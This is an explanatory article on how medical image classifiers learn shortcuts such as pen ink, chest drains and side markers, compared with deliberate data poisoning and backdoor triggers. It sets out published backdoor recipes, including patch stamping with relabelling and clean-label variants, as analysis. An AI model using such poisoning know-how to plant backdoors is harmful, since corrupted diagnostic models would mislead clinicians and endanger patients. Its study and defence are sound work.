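# Natural trigger-like patterns in medical images: shortcuts, unintended poisoning and the problem of attribution

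## Classifiers, shortcuts, poisoning and backdoors

Medical image analysis uses trained models to assign diagnoses to images such as skin photographs, X-rays and scans, or to outline organs and tumours in them. Such a model can come to depend on something in the image that is unrelated to the disease. For example, it might rate a harmless mole as a probable melanoma when there is a violet pen mark beside it, then rate the same mole as benign in a photograph taken after the mark is wiped away. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) documents this kind of error in a melanoma classifier approved for the European market.

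The two photographs show that the ink changed the answer, but not how the model came to respond to ink. Clinics may draw on suspicious moles more often than on harmless ones, so that the melanoma pictures in the training data happened to contain more ink. Or somebody may have added ink to a few hundred training pictures and labelled them all as melanoma, intending to make use of it later. The wrong diagnosis can look exactly the same in both cases.

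### How a model learns from labelled images

An image classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, often millions of them. It takes in the pixels of an image and gives out a probability for each class, say 0.9 for melanoma and 0.1 for benign, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. To set the adjustable numbers (the parameters), developers collect images whose correct class, or label, they already know. They also choose a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the labels. Training is then a search for the parameters with the smallest total loss. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, slightly simplified:

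$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so a computer calculates the loss on a few images at a time, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Images that the model gets badly wrong usually change the parameters more than images it already gets right, which matters for poisoning. Developers then measure accuracy on labelled images that they kept out of training.

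A segmentation model classifies each pixel. Its label is a mask in which an expert has marked the pixels that belong to the lesion or organ. The model predicts a mask, and the loss compares the two. For example, in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on skin images with a loss that measures how poorly the two masks overlap.

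The formula has no term for disease, so the loss falls whenever the outputs get closer to the labels, whichever image features brought them closer. If ink tends to accompany melanoma in the training images, a parameter change that makes the model respond to ink lowers the loss, and training keeps that change.

In a toy demonstration from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location. A person would have used shape. But shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the training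 images equally well, and nothing in the data indicated which rule the researchers intended.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the medical finding that developers want the model to recognise. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists several names for reliance on such features: spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans behavior", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. Many medical shortcuts are artefacts, which are things in the image, such as ink, that come from acquisition, annotation or processing rather than from the patient's body.

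Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of a pneumonia detector that performed well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on its scans. Since some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, the hospital alone was a fairly good predictor of the disease.

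The ordinary accuracy check could not have exposed this. Developers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so the link between the token and pneumonia is present in both. A model that relies on a shortcut therefore passes the test, unlike an overfitted model, which has picked up accidents of individual training images and does poorly on held-out ones. The shortcut model fails only on images in which the link is missing or reversed, and somebody has to find or make those images. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much either, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, because the systematic bias grows with the collection.

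A model may not use a correlation that is present in the data, though. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between the presence of a correlation and its use, and adds that a model's internal representation of an image can contain enough information to identify the scanner or hospital without the diagnosis depending on it. Establishing a shortcut requires changing the cue while keeping the patient's anatomy the same, then checking whether the model's answer changes.

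Segmentation models can also learn shortcuts, even though their task is to outline the structure itself. Lin and colleagues trained a model on fetal ultrasound images that carried text and calipers, the small markers that sonographers place at the two ends of a measurement. When they digitally removed these annotations from the test images, the model's outlines got worse in all four anatomical views. They found another shortcut in skin images. Photographers tend to centre the lesion, and many networks pad the border of an image with zeros. Together, though not separately, these practices led the model to treat pixels near the padding as background, so it missed lesions near the edge of the image.

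### Data poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Security researchers normally assume there is an attacker. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning attacks broadly as adversarial attacks at the training stage. But training data can also become corrupt without anyone intending it, and whether the definition should require intent is an open question.

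Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and routine accuracy checks tend to catch it. A backdoor is harder to notice because it leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. It is a learned link between a trigger and a particular output, where the trigger is a pattern that moves the model towards that output when it appears in an input. A hospital could test a model with a backdoor on thousands of its own images and find nothing wrong, provided none of them contained the trigger.

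Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017. They had in mind a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model, tests the result on private images, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The attacker must therefore pass the test and still gain control of the model. The classic construction manages both, and it is simple:

1. The attacker chooses a fixed patch, such as a small white square, and a target class.
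2. They take a small share of the training images at random, stamp the patch on each one, and change its label to the target class.
3. They return these images, the carriers of the pattern, to the training set, and training proceeds as usual.

The untouched images are labelled correctly, so the model learns the real task from them. The stamped images vary in content and share only the patch and the target label, so the easiest way to lower the loss on them is to predict the target class whenever the patch is present. After training, the attacker can stamp the patch on any image and expect the model to predict the target class. Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign model that classified a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point.

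The same recipe works on medical images with little adjustment. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested it in *FIBA* as a baseline for their own, subtler attack. They used 25,331 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin) in eight diagnostic categories, stamped a white patch of six by six pixels on 10% of the training images, and relabelled those as actinic keratosis, a scaly lesion caused by sun damage. The resulting model assigned 99.85% of patched test images to that class. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 86.07%, against 86.15% for a model trained on clean data, a gap much smaller than the variation between their own repetitions. For segmentation models trained on kidney scans, they designed their attacks so that the trigger would make the model mark tumour pixels as part of the healthy organ, hiding the tumour within an otherwise plausible outline.

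All of these backdoors are injected, meaning that someone put them there on purpose, whereas a natural backdoor appears in a model nobody tampered with. A trigger's appearance is a poor guide to whether the backdoor was injected. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes "semantic" triggers, which are ordinary objects, such as a pair of glasses, that an attacker chooses because they don't attract attention. Since injected and natural triggers can look alike, pen ink on a training photograph is weak evidence of an attack. The survey also describes attackers who alter a finished model's parameters directly, which may leave no trace in the training data, so clean training photographs are weak evidence that no attack took place.

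### Wrong labels and correct labels

The classic backdoor attack can be discovered through the wrong labels it leaves in the training data, such as "bird" on a picture of a frog stamped with a patch. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily such images can be found. They hid 100 of them among 50,000 images, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the whole set by loss. Inspecting the roughly 300 images with the highest loss by hand revealed about 20 of the planted ones. This was a fifth of the poisoned images, found by checking well under 1% of the data, and finding just one would be enough to raise the alarm.

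Correct-label poisoning (also called "clean-label" poisoning) avoids the problem. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and changes no labels, so a reviewer sees a bird labelled as a bird. The basic version of this attack barely works. Turner and colleagues found that even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The model can already recognise the bird without the trigger, so its loss on the image is low and learning the trigger would reduce it only slightly.

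They got the attack to work by making the stamped images harder to classify. One version used a generative network to blend each image slightly towards another class, and the other added small disturbances designed to confuse a separately trained model. A person would still accept the label, but the model now had trouble classifying the image by its content, so it relied on the patch. NIST notes that correct-label attacks typically need more poisoned images than classic ones but are more realistic, since an attacker often has no control over who assigns the labels.

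A photograph of a real melanoma with ink beside it has a correct label. A few thousand such photographs have the same form as a correct-label poisoning attack, except that clinical routine, rather than an attacker, introduced the pattern. Checking the diagnoses would not reveal any errors. The experiment by Turner and colleagues also suggests that models do not always learn to rely on a predictive feature. A pattern may have little effect if it only repeats information the model can easily get from the rest of the image. Ink would therefore probably do the most damage where the disease is hard to read from the image, which is common in medicine.

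### Four measures

The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the output intended by whoever planted it. Turner and colleagues sensibly count only images from outside the target class, since a model that labels a real melanoma as melanoma is giving the correct answer. The rate also needs a baseline. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a chest X-ray model by adding black pixels to 40% of the training images, a much larger share than Feng and colleagues used. They counted a success whenever the model gave the target disease a probability of at least 0.6 in an X-ray without that disease. A single pixel was enough for a peak rate of 100%, but their control on clean data peaked at 57% by the same criterion, with wide variation between runs. Nobody intends an output for an accidental pattern, so the nearest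 equivalent is how often adding the pattern changes the model's answer to one particular class, compared with how often the model gives that answer without it.

The false positive rate of a backdoor detector is the share of clean cases it wrongly flags. A detector with a rate of 5% would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 clean models. Doctors use the same term for the share of healthy patients who test positive.

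AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The backdoored X-ray models of Nwadike and colleagues peaked between 0.82 and 0.85 on clean images, against 0.85 in the control, so a user monitoring AUROC would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can also fail to reflect a shift in the scores. If ink raised every mole's melanoma score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but more harmless moles would cross the cut-off for a biopsy.

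Dice overlap measures segmentation. If $X$ is the set of pixels that the model marked and $Y$ the set that the expert marked, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. In the ultrasound experiment by Lin and colleagues, removing the text and calipers lowered the average Dice from 0.77 to 0.71 for the fetal head and from 0.94 to 0.92 for the femur. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) cautions that the measure can punish errors on small lesions out of proportion, so a drop of a few points is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the thing outlined.

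The dermatologist's two photographs raise three questions. Why does a mark made for ordinary clinical reasons affect a model the way a planted trigger does? What harm does it do to patients, with or without an attacker? And how far do such marks obscure whether anyone attacked the model? The last may be the hardest to answer, because NIST cites a result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack.

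## Why ordinary medical images contain patterns that can work as triggers

An ordinary mark can work as a trigger when it resembles a trigger in form and appears more often with one diagnosis than with another in the training data. Most triggers in backdoor experiments are small, high in contrast, almost identical from image to image and always in the same place, because networks detect such patterns easily. Rulers, side markers and black borders share several of these properties.

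A model does not learn to respond to a pattern merely because it looks like a backdoor trigger. *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars, 2026) points out that a black border's influence may cancel out if it appears equally often in every class. The border could still accidentally set off a backdoor already planted in the model, since black edges, colour patches, noise and text are all common triggers. *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows natural lookalikes of these triggers in endoscopy and ultrasound images. A pattern can also correlate with a class without looking like a common trigger, for instance when faint noise is spread over a whole X-ray.

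The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pattern goes with a disease:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{disease})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{no disease})}$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the pattern carries no information about the diagnosis. Raw counts can be misleading because most images in the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) are benign. Nikulins and colleagues found 335 images with pen marks in the archive, 294 of them benign and 41 malignant. Taken alone, these counts seem to suggest that ink goes with harmless moles. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 21,654 ISIC images, of which 10.5% were malignant. If the proportion was similar in the images that Nikulins and colleagues examined, the likelihood ratio of ink for malignancy was about 1.2, so ink carried almost no information about the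 diagnosis.

Nikulins and colleagues then created the missing correlation by putting all 335 images in the malignant class, where they made up a tenth of the 3,350 images. This made a backdoor out of marks that clinicians had already drawn, so the attack consisted only of changing labels.

### Where the patterns come from

*Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts potential shortcuts in medical images by origin. Those that come from the patient are either demographic (age, sex) or anatomical. Those that come from the environment are either external objects, such as devices and tags, or traces of the imaging process, such as noise and blur. Treatment devices are worth separating from other objects, since a chest drain and a pen mark get into the picture for different reasons.

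Skin photographs contain many objects and marks. Some dermatologists draw on the skin to show where a lesion is, or lay a ruler beside it to show its size (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021, *Skin Deep Unlearning*). Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026, *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*) examined the 25,331 images in the ISIC 2019 collection and found ink in 621 (2.5%) and rulers in 3,445 (14%). Feng and colleagues used the same number of images for their white-square attack. The ink varies more than a stamped square, since it may be red, blue, purple, green or black and may lie on the skin, on hair or on the lesion itself. Nikulins and colleagues also list date stamps, blue cloths and small marker objects.

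These objects differ in how easily a simple rule can find them. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei found many of the ink-marked images with a colour filter and picked out the rest by hand. The same filter failed on rulers, probably because ruler lines have pixel values similar to those of hair.

X-rays carry letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and mammograms carry text that names the view. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary signs that the mammography text can act as a shortcut.

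Treatment devices include chest drains, breathing tubes, heart monitor cables and metal plates in bones. A chest drain is a tube inserted through the chest wall to let out air or fluid. Its path varies from patient to patient, so its position isn't fixed like that of a stamped patch, but it has sharp edges and a shape unlike anything in the body.

Acquisition also leaves traces in images. Because the lens of a dermatoscope is circular, it often darkens the corners of the photograph or surrounds it with a black frame. Wegley and colleagues found these artifacts in 9,187 of the ISIC images, more than a third. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes the archive's varied sources, which include slide scans, video stills and images taken through lenses 10 to 30 millimetres in diameter. Sonographers freeze the ultrasound picture and then add text and calipers to it.

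Other acquisition traces are invisible to people. Juodelyte and colleagues added noise to X-rays that was too faint for them to see, and models still used it. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei cite evidence that networks can easily distinguish camera models by their pictures. A trace like this has no edges and no location, so a reviewer looking for suspicious marks would miss it. Very regular acquisition can also help an attacker. Brain MRI scans usually have a uniformly black background, and Nikulins and colleagues made a trigger by changing every background pixel from 0 to 1.

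Anatomy is the hard case because a structure can be medically important yet irrelevant to what the model is supposed to detect. A model trained to detect enlarged hearts should respond to an enlarged heart, but a model trained to detect collapsed lungs should not, even if the two conditions often occur together in its training data. Whether a device is a shortcut can also depend on the label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a collection of bone X-rays labelled only normal or abnormal, in which metal implants belong to the abnormal class. Recognising the metal is correct for that task, but it would be a shortcut in a fracture detector.

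A patient's position can change how their anatomy looks on an image. In the usual chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam enters from the back. For a patient who cannot leave the bed, it typically enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger because it lies further from the detector. The images given to a model therefore differ in apparent anatomy partly because of how ill the patients were. Lin and colleagues note that the tremor of Parkinson's disease can also blur an MRI scan, as can dementia when it prevents a patient from following instructions to lie still. The disease causes this blur, but through the patient's movement in the scanner rather than through changes visible in the brain itself.

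It is also easy to mistake one kind of source for another. Pneumothorax models had performed differently on men and women, which looked like an effect of anatomy. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the difference was no longer statistically significant once the data were balanced for chest drains, which one sex had more often than the other. Anatomical shortcuts are also hard to test, because a researcher who edits an X-ray to make the heart smaller can't be sure that the rest of the chest looks as it would with a smaller heart. Ink on a photograph is easier to test, since a researcher can remove it and compare the model's outputs.

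### How clinical routine links patterns to diagnoses

Treatment follows diagnosis, so signs of treatment accumulate in the images of people who have the disease. A chest drain, for example, is usually there because a doctor has already found a collapsed lung. Repeated imaging probably strengthens this link, because an untreated collapse may appear on only one film before doctors act, while the drain appears on every follow-up film until they remove it. The widely used chest X-ray collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) contains 112,120 films of 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 films each.

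The severity of an illness affects how staff take the image. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) gives the example of bedridden patients, whose X-rays show the front-to-back view far more often. Hospitals commonly take these X-rays with portable machines, whose images may differ in contrast and sharpness. A model can also use ventilators and heart-monitor cables to recognise that a patient is receiving intensive treatment.

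Doctors also mark findings that worry them, for example by drawing in ink around suspicious moles. In ultrasound, however, sonographers place calipers mainly on high-quality images, according to Lin and colleagues, and the text and calipers are specific to each anatomical view. A pattern can also be correlated with benign findings. Rieger and colleagues found coloured patches, which they describe as band-aids, in about half of the benign images in their collection and in none of the malignant ones. A model that learns this correlation may call a melanoma benign because there is a patch next to it, which is arguably a worse mistake than a false alarm caused by ink.

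The largest correlations can come from how people assemble the data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients, so they took positives from one source and negatives from another. Any difference between the sources then correlated with the diagnosis. The 2020 study of COVID-19 datasets cites a network that identified the source of an X-ray with over 90% accuracy from the border of the image alone, which shows no lung. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, deliberately recreated the problem by taking 90% of their pneumonia films from one hospital's collection and 90% of their healthy films from another's. A pneumonia film was therefore nine times as likely as a healthy one to come from the first collection.

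A marker can also become a cue in data from a single hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for PadChest, a collection from one Spanish hospital with two makes of X-ray machine. Films from one make have an "R" marker in the corner. In the training set, collapsed lungs made up only 0.08% of the films from that make and 0.64% of those from the other, though this difference rests on just 248 cases. For enlarged hearts, the shares were 8.7% and 9.3%. The marker is therefore an informative cue for collapsed lungs but almost useless for enlarged hearts.

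Many large X-ray collections use labels that computer programs extracted from radiologists' reports, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that this may be one way shortcuts entered the data. For example, a report on a treated patient might mention the pneumothorax mainly to explain the drain, and a program could then label the X-ray positive even though the lung had already re-expanded.

### A worked example: the chest drain

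Suppose a hospital collects 10,000 chest X-rays, and 1,000 of them show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A drain is visible in 600 of these. A drain is also visible in 90 of the other 9,000, perhaps because the lung has re-expanded or the drain is there to remove fluid.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drain | 600 | 90 | 690 |
| No drain | 400 | 8,910 | 9,310 |
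| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The drain appears in 60% of the positive films and 1% of the negative ones, so its likelihood ratio is 60. Before anyone looks at a film, the odds of a collapsed lung are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 60 gives odds of 60 to 9, a probability of 0.87, which matches the table (600 out of 690). Without a drain, the probability is 400 out of 9,310, or 0.043.

Now imagine a model that does nothing except look for the drain. Its AUROC depends on how it ranks random pairs of one positive and one negative film, with ties counting half. The positive film has a drain and the negative film does not in 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594 of such pairs. Both films have a drain, or neither does, in another 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.99 = 0.402. The AUROC is therefore

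$$0.594 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.402) = 0.795$$

The model would be 95.1% accurate without having learned anything about lungs, although labelling every film healthy would already give 90%.

The 400 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain all get a probability of 0.043, the same as a healthy person without a drain. The AUROC for distinguishing these patients from the healthy ones drops to 0.495, marginally worse than guessing. Yet they most need to be detected because, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas a treated one is usually benign. A model that relies on the drain detects patients whom doctors have already treated but misses the untreated ones. Real models can fail in much the same way. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports chance-level classification of small pneumothoraces without a chest tube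 when only a simple classifier was trained on top of each model.

In the NIH test set that Pedersen and colleagues used, 10.4% of films were positive for pneumothorax, and 1,692 of the 2,665 positive films (63%) had a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, using a radiologist's labels, put the share at 80%. The least certain of the numbers above is the 90 drains among the negative films. Pedersen and colleagues labelled the negative films with a program that marked 46% of them as having drains. That share would reduce the likelihood ratio to about 1.4, but the program's labels were unreliable. The researchers checked five images by eye and found that the program had missed a drain in three, so the true share is unknown.

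The uncertainty affects the AUROC much less than it affects how strongly a drain predicts a collapsed lung in an individual patient. If 900 negative films showed a drain instead of 90, the likelihood ratio would fall from 60 to 6 and the probability of a collapsed lung given a drain would fall from 0.87 to 0.40, but the AUROC would fall only from 0.795 to 0.75.

In the original example, 690 of the 10,000 films (6.9%) show a drain. Poisoning experiments often add the trigger to between 1% and 10% of the images, and both Feng and colleagues and Nikulins and colleagues chose 10%. Ordinary care can therefore produce as many images with a trigger-like pattern as an attacker would. The main difference is that a classic attacker gives every image with the trigger the target label, whereas 13% of the films with a drain are negative here. These exceptions weaken the link between the drain and the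 positive label, but most of it remains.

### Why training picks up easy features

A model can also lower its loss quickly by using the drain. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A model that ignored the images and gave every film a 10% probability of pneumothorax would have an average loss of 0.325. If it used only the drain, giving a probability of 0.87 to films with one and 0.043 to films without, its average loss would fall by 41% to 0.192, even though it had learned nothing about lungs.

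Models tend to learn such a feature early because the drain looks much the same in hundreds of films, so these films change the model's parameters in similar ways. The signs of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) are subtler. There may be only a thin line near the ribs, at a different place in each patient, so the changes from different films reinforce each other less. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students with no experience of medical imaging label the drains in their study, whereas Murali and colleagues note that pneumothorax is difficult even for radiologists.

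Once the model has learned to predict the disease from the drain, films with drains produce little loss and change the parameters less. Most of the positive examples then contribute little to learning the disease itself. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) finds a similar effect in a theoretical analysis of simplified networks, where the real task requires combining two inputs and the shortcut is a simpler linear rule. The shortcut competes with the real feature and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

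*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for which feature comes first. In its simplified model, the network learns the shortcut faster at the start of training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and of the real feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the shortcut points to the correct label. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the shortcut is no better than chance and the left side is zero. In the chest-drain example, with the two classes weighted equally, $\alpha$ is 0.795 and the bracket is 0.59, so the drain would have to be about 1.7 times as strong a signal as the disease. Nobody has measured these strengths for real X-rays, so this only illustrates how a conspicuous pattern can make up for an imperfect correlation.

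The condition also implies that models will not learn every correlated pattern, which Murali and colleagues tested. They joined two small pictures, one above the other, and made both predict the label perfectly in each of two experiments. The real task was to recognise the lower picture, a coat or a dress. When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, the network ignored the clothes, and its accuracy with the upper half blanked out was 51%. When the upper picture was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than the clothes, accuracy with the upper half blanked out was 99%.

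Murali and colleagues therefore call a shortcut harmful for a particular model if breaking its correlation with the label would make the training task harder. They measure difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its prediction for an image stops changing. On NIH films, they compared a dataset in which every patient with pneumothorax had a drain with one in which none did, using the same healthy patients in both. The average prediction depth was 53 with drains and 75 without. When they trained models on data with known shortcuts, they could see signs of the easy feature within the first two passes through the data.

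The evidence that networks learn easy features early in training is stronger than the evidence that those features sit in the early layers. Murali and colleagues saw early layers respond to drains and other artefacts, but Pedersen and colleagues found that confidence on films with and without drains diverged only in the last few blocks of a different network. The two results are hard to compare because the Pedersen network had already been trained on other X-rays and its main parameters stayed fixed.

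A model can move beyond a shortcut if doing so improves its predictions enough. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the errors it leaves. With more data, networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features, but only once the improvement in prediction outweighs the added complexity. In the chest-drain example, about two thirds of the loss that remains after the model learns to use the drain comes from the 400 untreated patients. Learning to detect the disease would therefore reduce the loss further, and more films of untreated patients would increase this benefit. If every positive film had a drain and no negative film did, the drain alone would predict every label, and learning to detect the disease would not improve the model's predictions, however many films the hospital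 collected.

How easy a pattern is to learn also depends on the model. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which a white patch sits in the left corner for even digits and the right corner for odd ones. An ordinary network learns the patch's location, but a network that processes image pieces without regard to their order cannot use it. Juodelyte and colleagues found that earlier training also matters. Models first trained on everyday photographs relied more on a small text tag than models first trained on medical scans, possibly because letters help to recognise objects such as keyboards. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shows that changing the activation function, the simple operation each unit applies to its input, can steer a network towards one of two equally predictive features, though it does not prevent all shortcuts.

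How much a pattern differs between classes also affects how heavily models rely on it. In the experiments of Juodelyte and colleagues, models relied heavily on noise when only one class had it, but less when both classes had noise and only the amount differed. For *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) built sets of breast MRI scans in which all the tumour images shared one property and all the tumour-free images another. Accuracy on unbiased test images was 69 to 77% when the property was ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, and 52 to 55% when it was the scanner's magnetic field strength or the vertical orientation of the image. Models trained on randomly chosen patients reached 77 to 82%. The researchers could not tell the two field strengths apart by eye, although an upside-down image is easy to recognise.

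## Experiments on models that rely on marks, devices and scanner traces

Won and colleagues deliberately built the correlations into their breast MRI datasets. Other researchers have tested models trained on images largely as hospitals and public archives supplied them. The most convincing tests change only the suspected cue. Weaker tests compare different groups of patients, hide part of the image, or map which pixels influenced the model's output.

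A mark can shift a model's output without changing the diagnosis, for example by raising the probability of melanoma from 0.1 to 0.3. The diagnosis changes only when the probability crosses the cut-off between two diagnoses. A well-planted trigger changes the diagnosis for nearly every image, as the white square used by Feng and colleagues did. The closer a natural pattern comes to this rate, the easier it is to mistake for a planted trigger.

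### Swapping, adding and removing marks

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported models that detected the infection in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network of the same kind to find out what it responded to. Their 408 positive films came from journal figures and websites, and the negative films from the NIH collection. The side markers in the two sources differ in style.

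Heatmaps of influential pixels highlighted the lungs in some films, but also the side markers, the image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative film. They measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19, which for a probability $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The negative film's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 with the marker from the positive film. This multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a probability of 1 in 100,000 to 91%. The positive film's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. That would change the model's prediction to negative for a film it had rated 99% likely to be positive, but not for one rated 99.9%.

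Pasting any foreign patch into an X-ray might change a model's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of these lowered the positive film's score more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score more. In another test, they moved the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive films. The log odds rose by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. These results are strong for the films tested, but one pair of films cannot show how often a marker would decide the diagnosis.

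Tests on other hospitals' films provide the evidence that the problem was widespread. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish films and testing on the first collection gave a similar drop, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region and research team. Simpler networks did no better.

The drop might also have arisen because journals tend to print X-rays with obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs can look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test counting a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. They also warn that the remaining performance was not necessarily due to the disease. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray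 beam in both collections, so a shortcut based on either could work at a new hospital too.

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied the coloured patches that Rieger and colleagues had found only beside benign lesions in the ISIC archive. They identified the patches as colour calibration charts rather than band-aids. After training a standard network on 80% of 21,804 images, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them next to cancers in the test set. They discarded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361.

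The model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected, fell from 0.886 without a patch to 0.191 with one. Its answer changed from malignant to benign in 69.5% of the 361 pictures of cancers, which is nearly four in five of the cancers it had caught before. (The paper describes the 69.5% as a share of the cancers already caught, but the two sensitivities imply that it is a share of all 361.) Expressed as an attack success rate, the result is 81%, the share of cancers the model called benign when a patch was present, compared with 11% without one. A calibration chart that nobody meant as a trigger therefore came fairly close to the success rate of a planted trigger.

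The pasted patch might have covered something useful in the picture. To check, the researchers filled the same area with artificial skin instead, and the large drops did not occur.

In a further control, Nauta and colleagues retrained the network after replacing every patch in the training images with artificial skin, so it could not learn to associate patches with benign lesions. Pasting patches into the test images still reduced its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512 and changed 33.5% of its predictions. They suggest that the predictions became unreliable because the patches were unlike anything in the new training data. If so, the learned shortcut accounts for perhaps half of the changed predictions in the original model, and the unfamiliarity of the patches accounts for the rest. A strong response to a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the pattern was in the training data, let alone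 that someone planted it there.

Removing the patches had a milder effect. When the researchers removed them from benign test images, the predicted probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of cases, by 0.27 on average, but only 21.1% of the images crossed the cut-off. The model could apparently recognise many of these lesions as benign from other information. Nauta and colleagues also suspect that the patches occurred mainly in images that were easy to classify. The original model's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly classified, was 0.750 on the whole test set but only 0.537 on images without patches. A clinic that did not use calibration charts would therefore have had far more false alarms than expected from the overall specificity.

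*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* tested how surgical ink affects a commercial product, using three sets of images of 130 moles and melanomas each. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the ink raised the product's melanoma scores and significantly reduced its specificity, because more harmless moles scored above the cut-off. This is the opposite of the error caused by coloured patches, and would lead to unnecessary biopsies rather than missed cancers.

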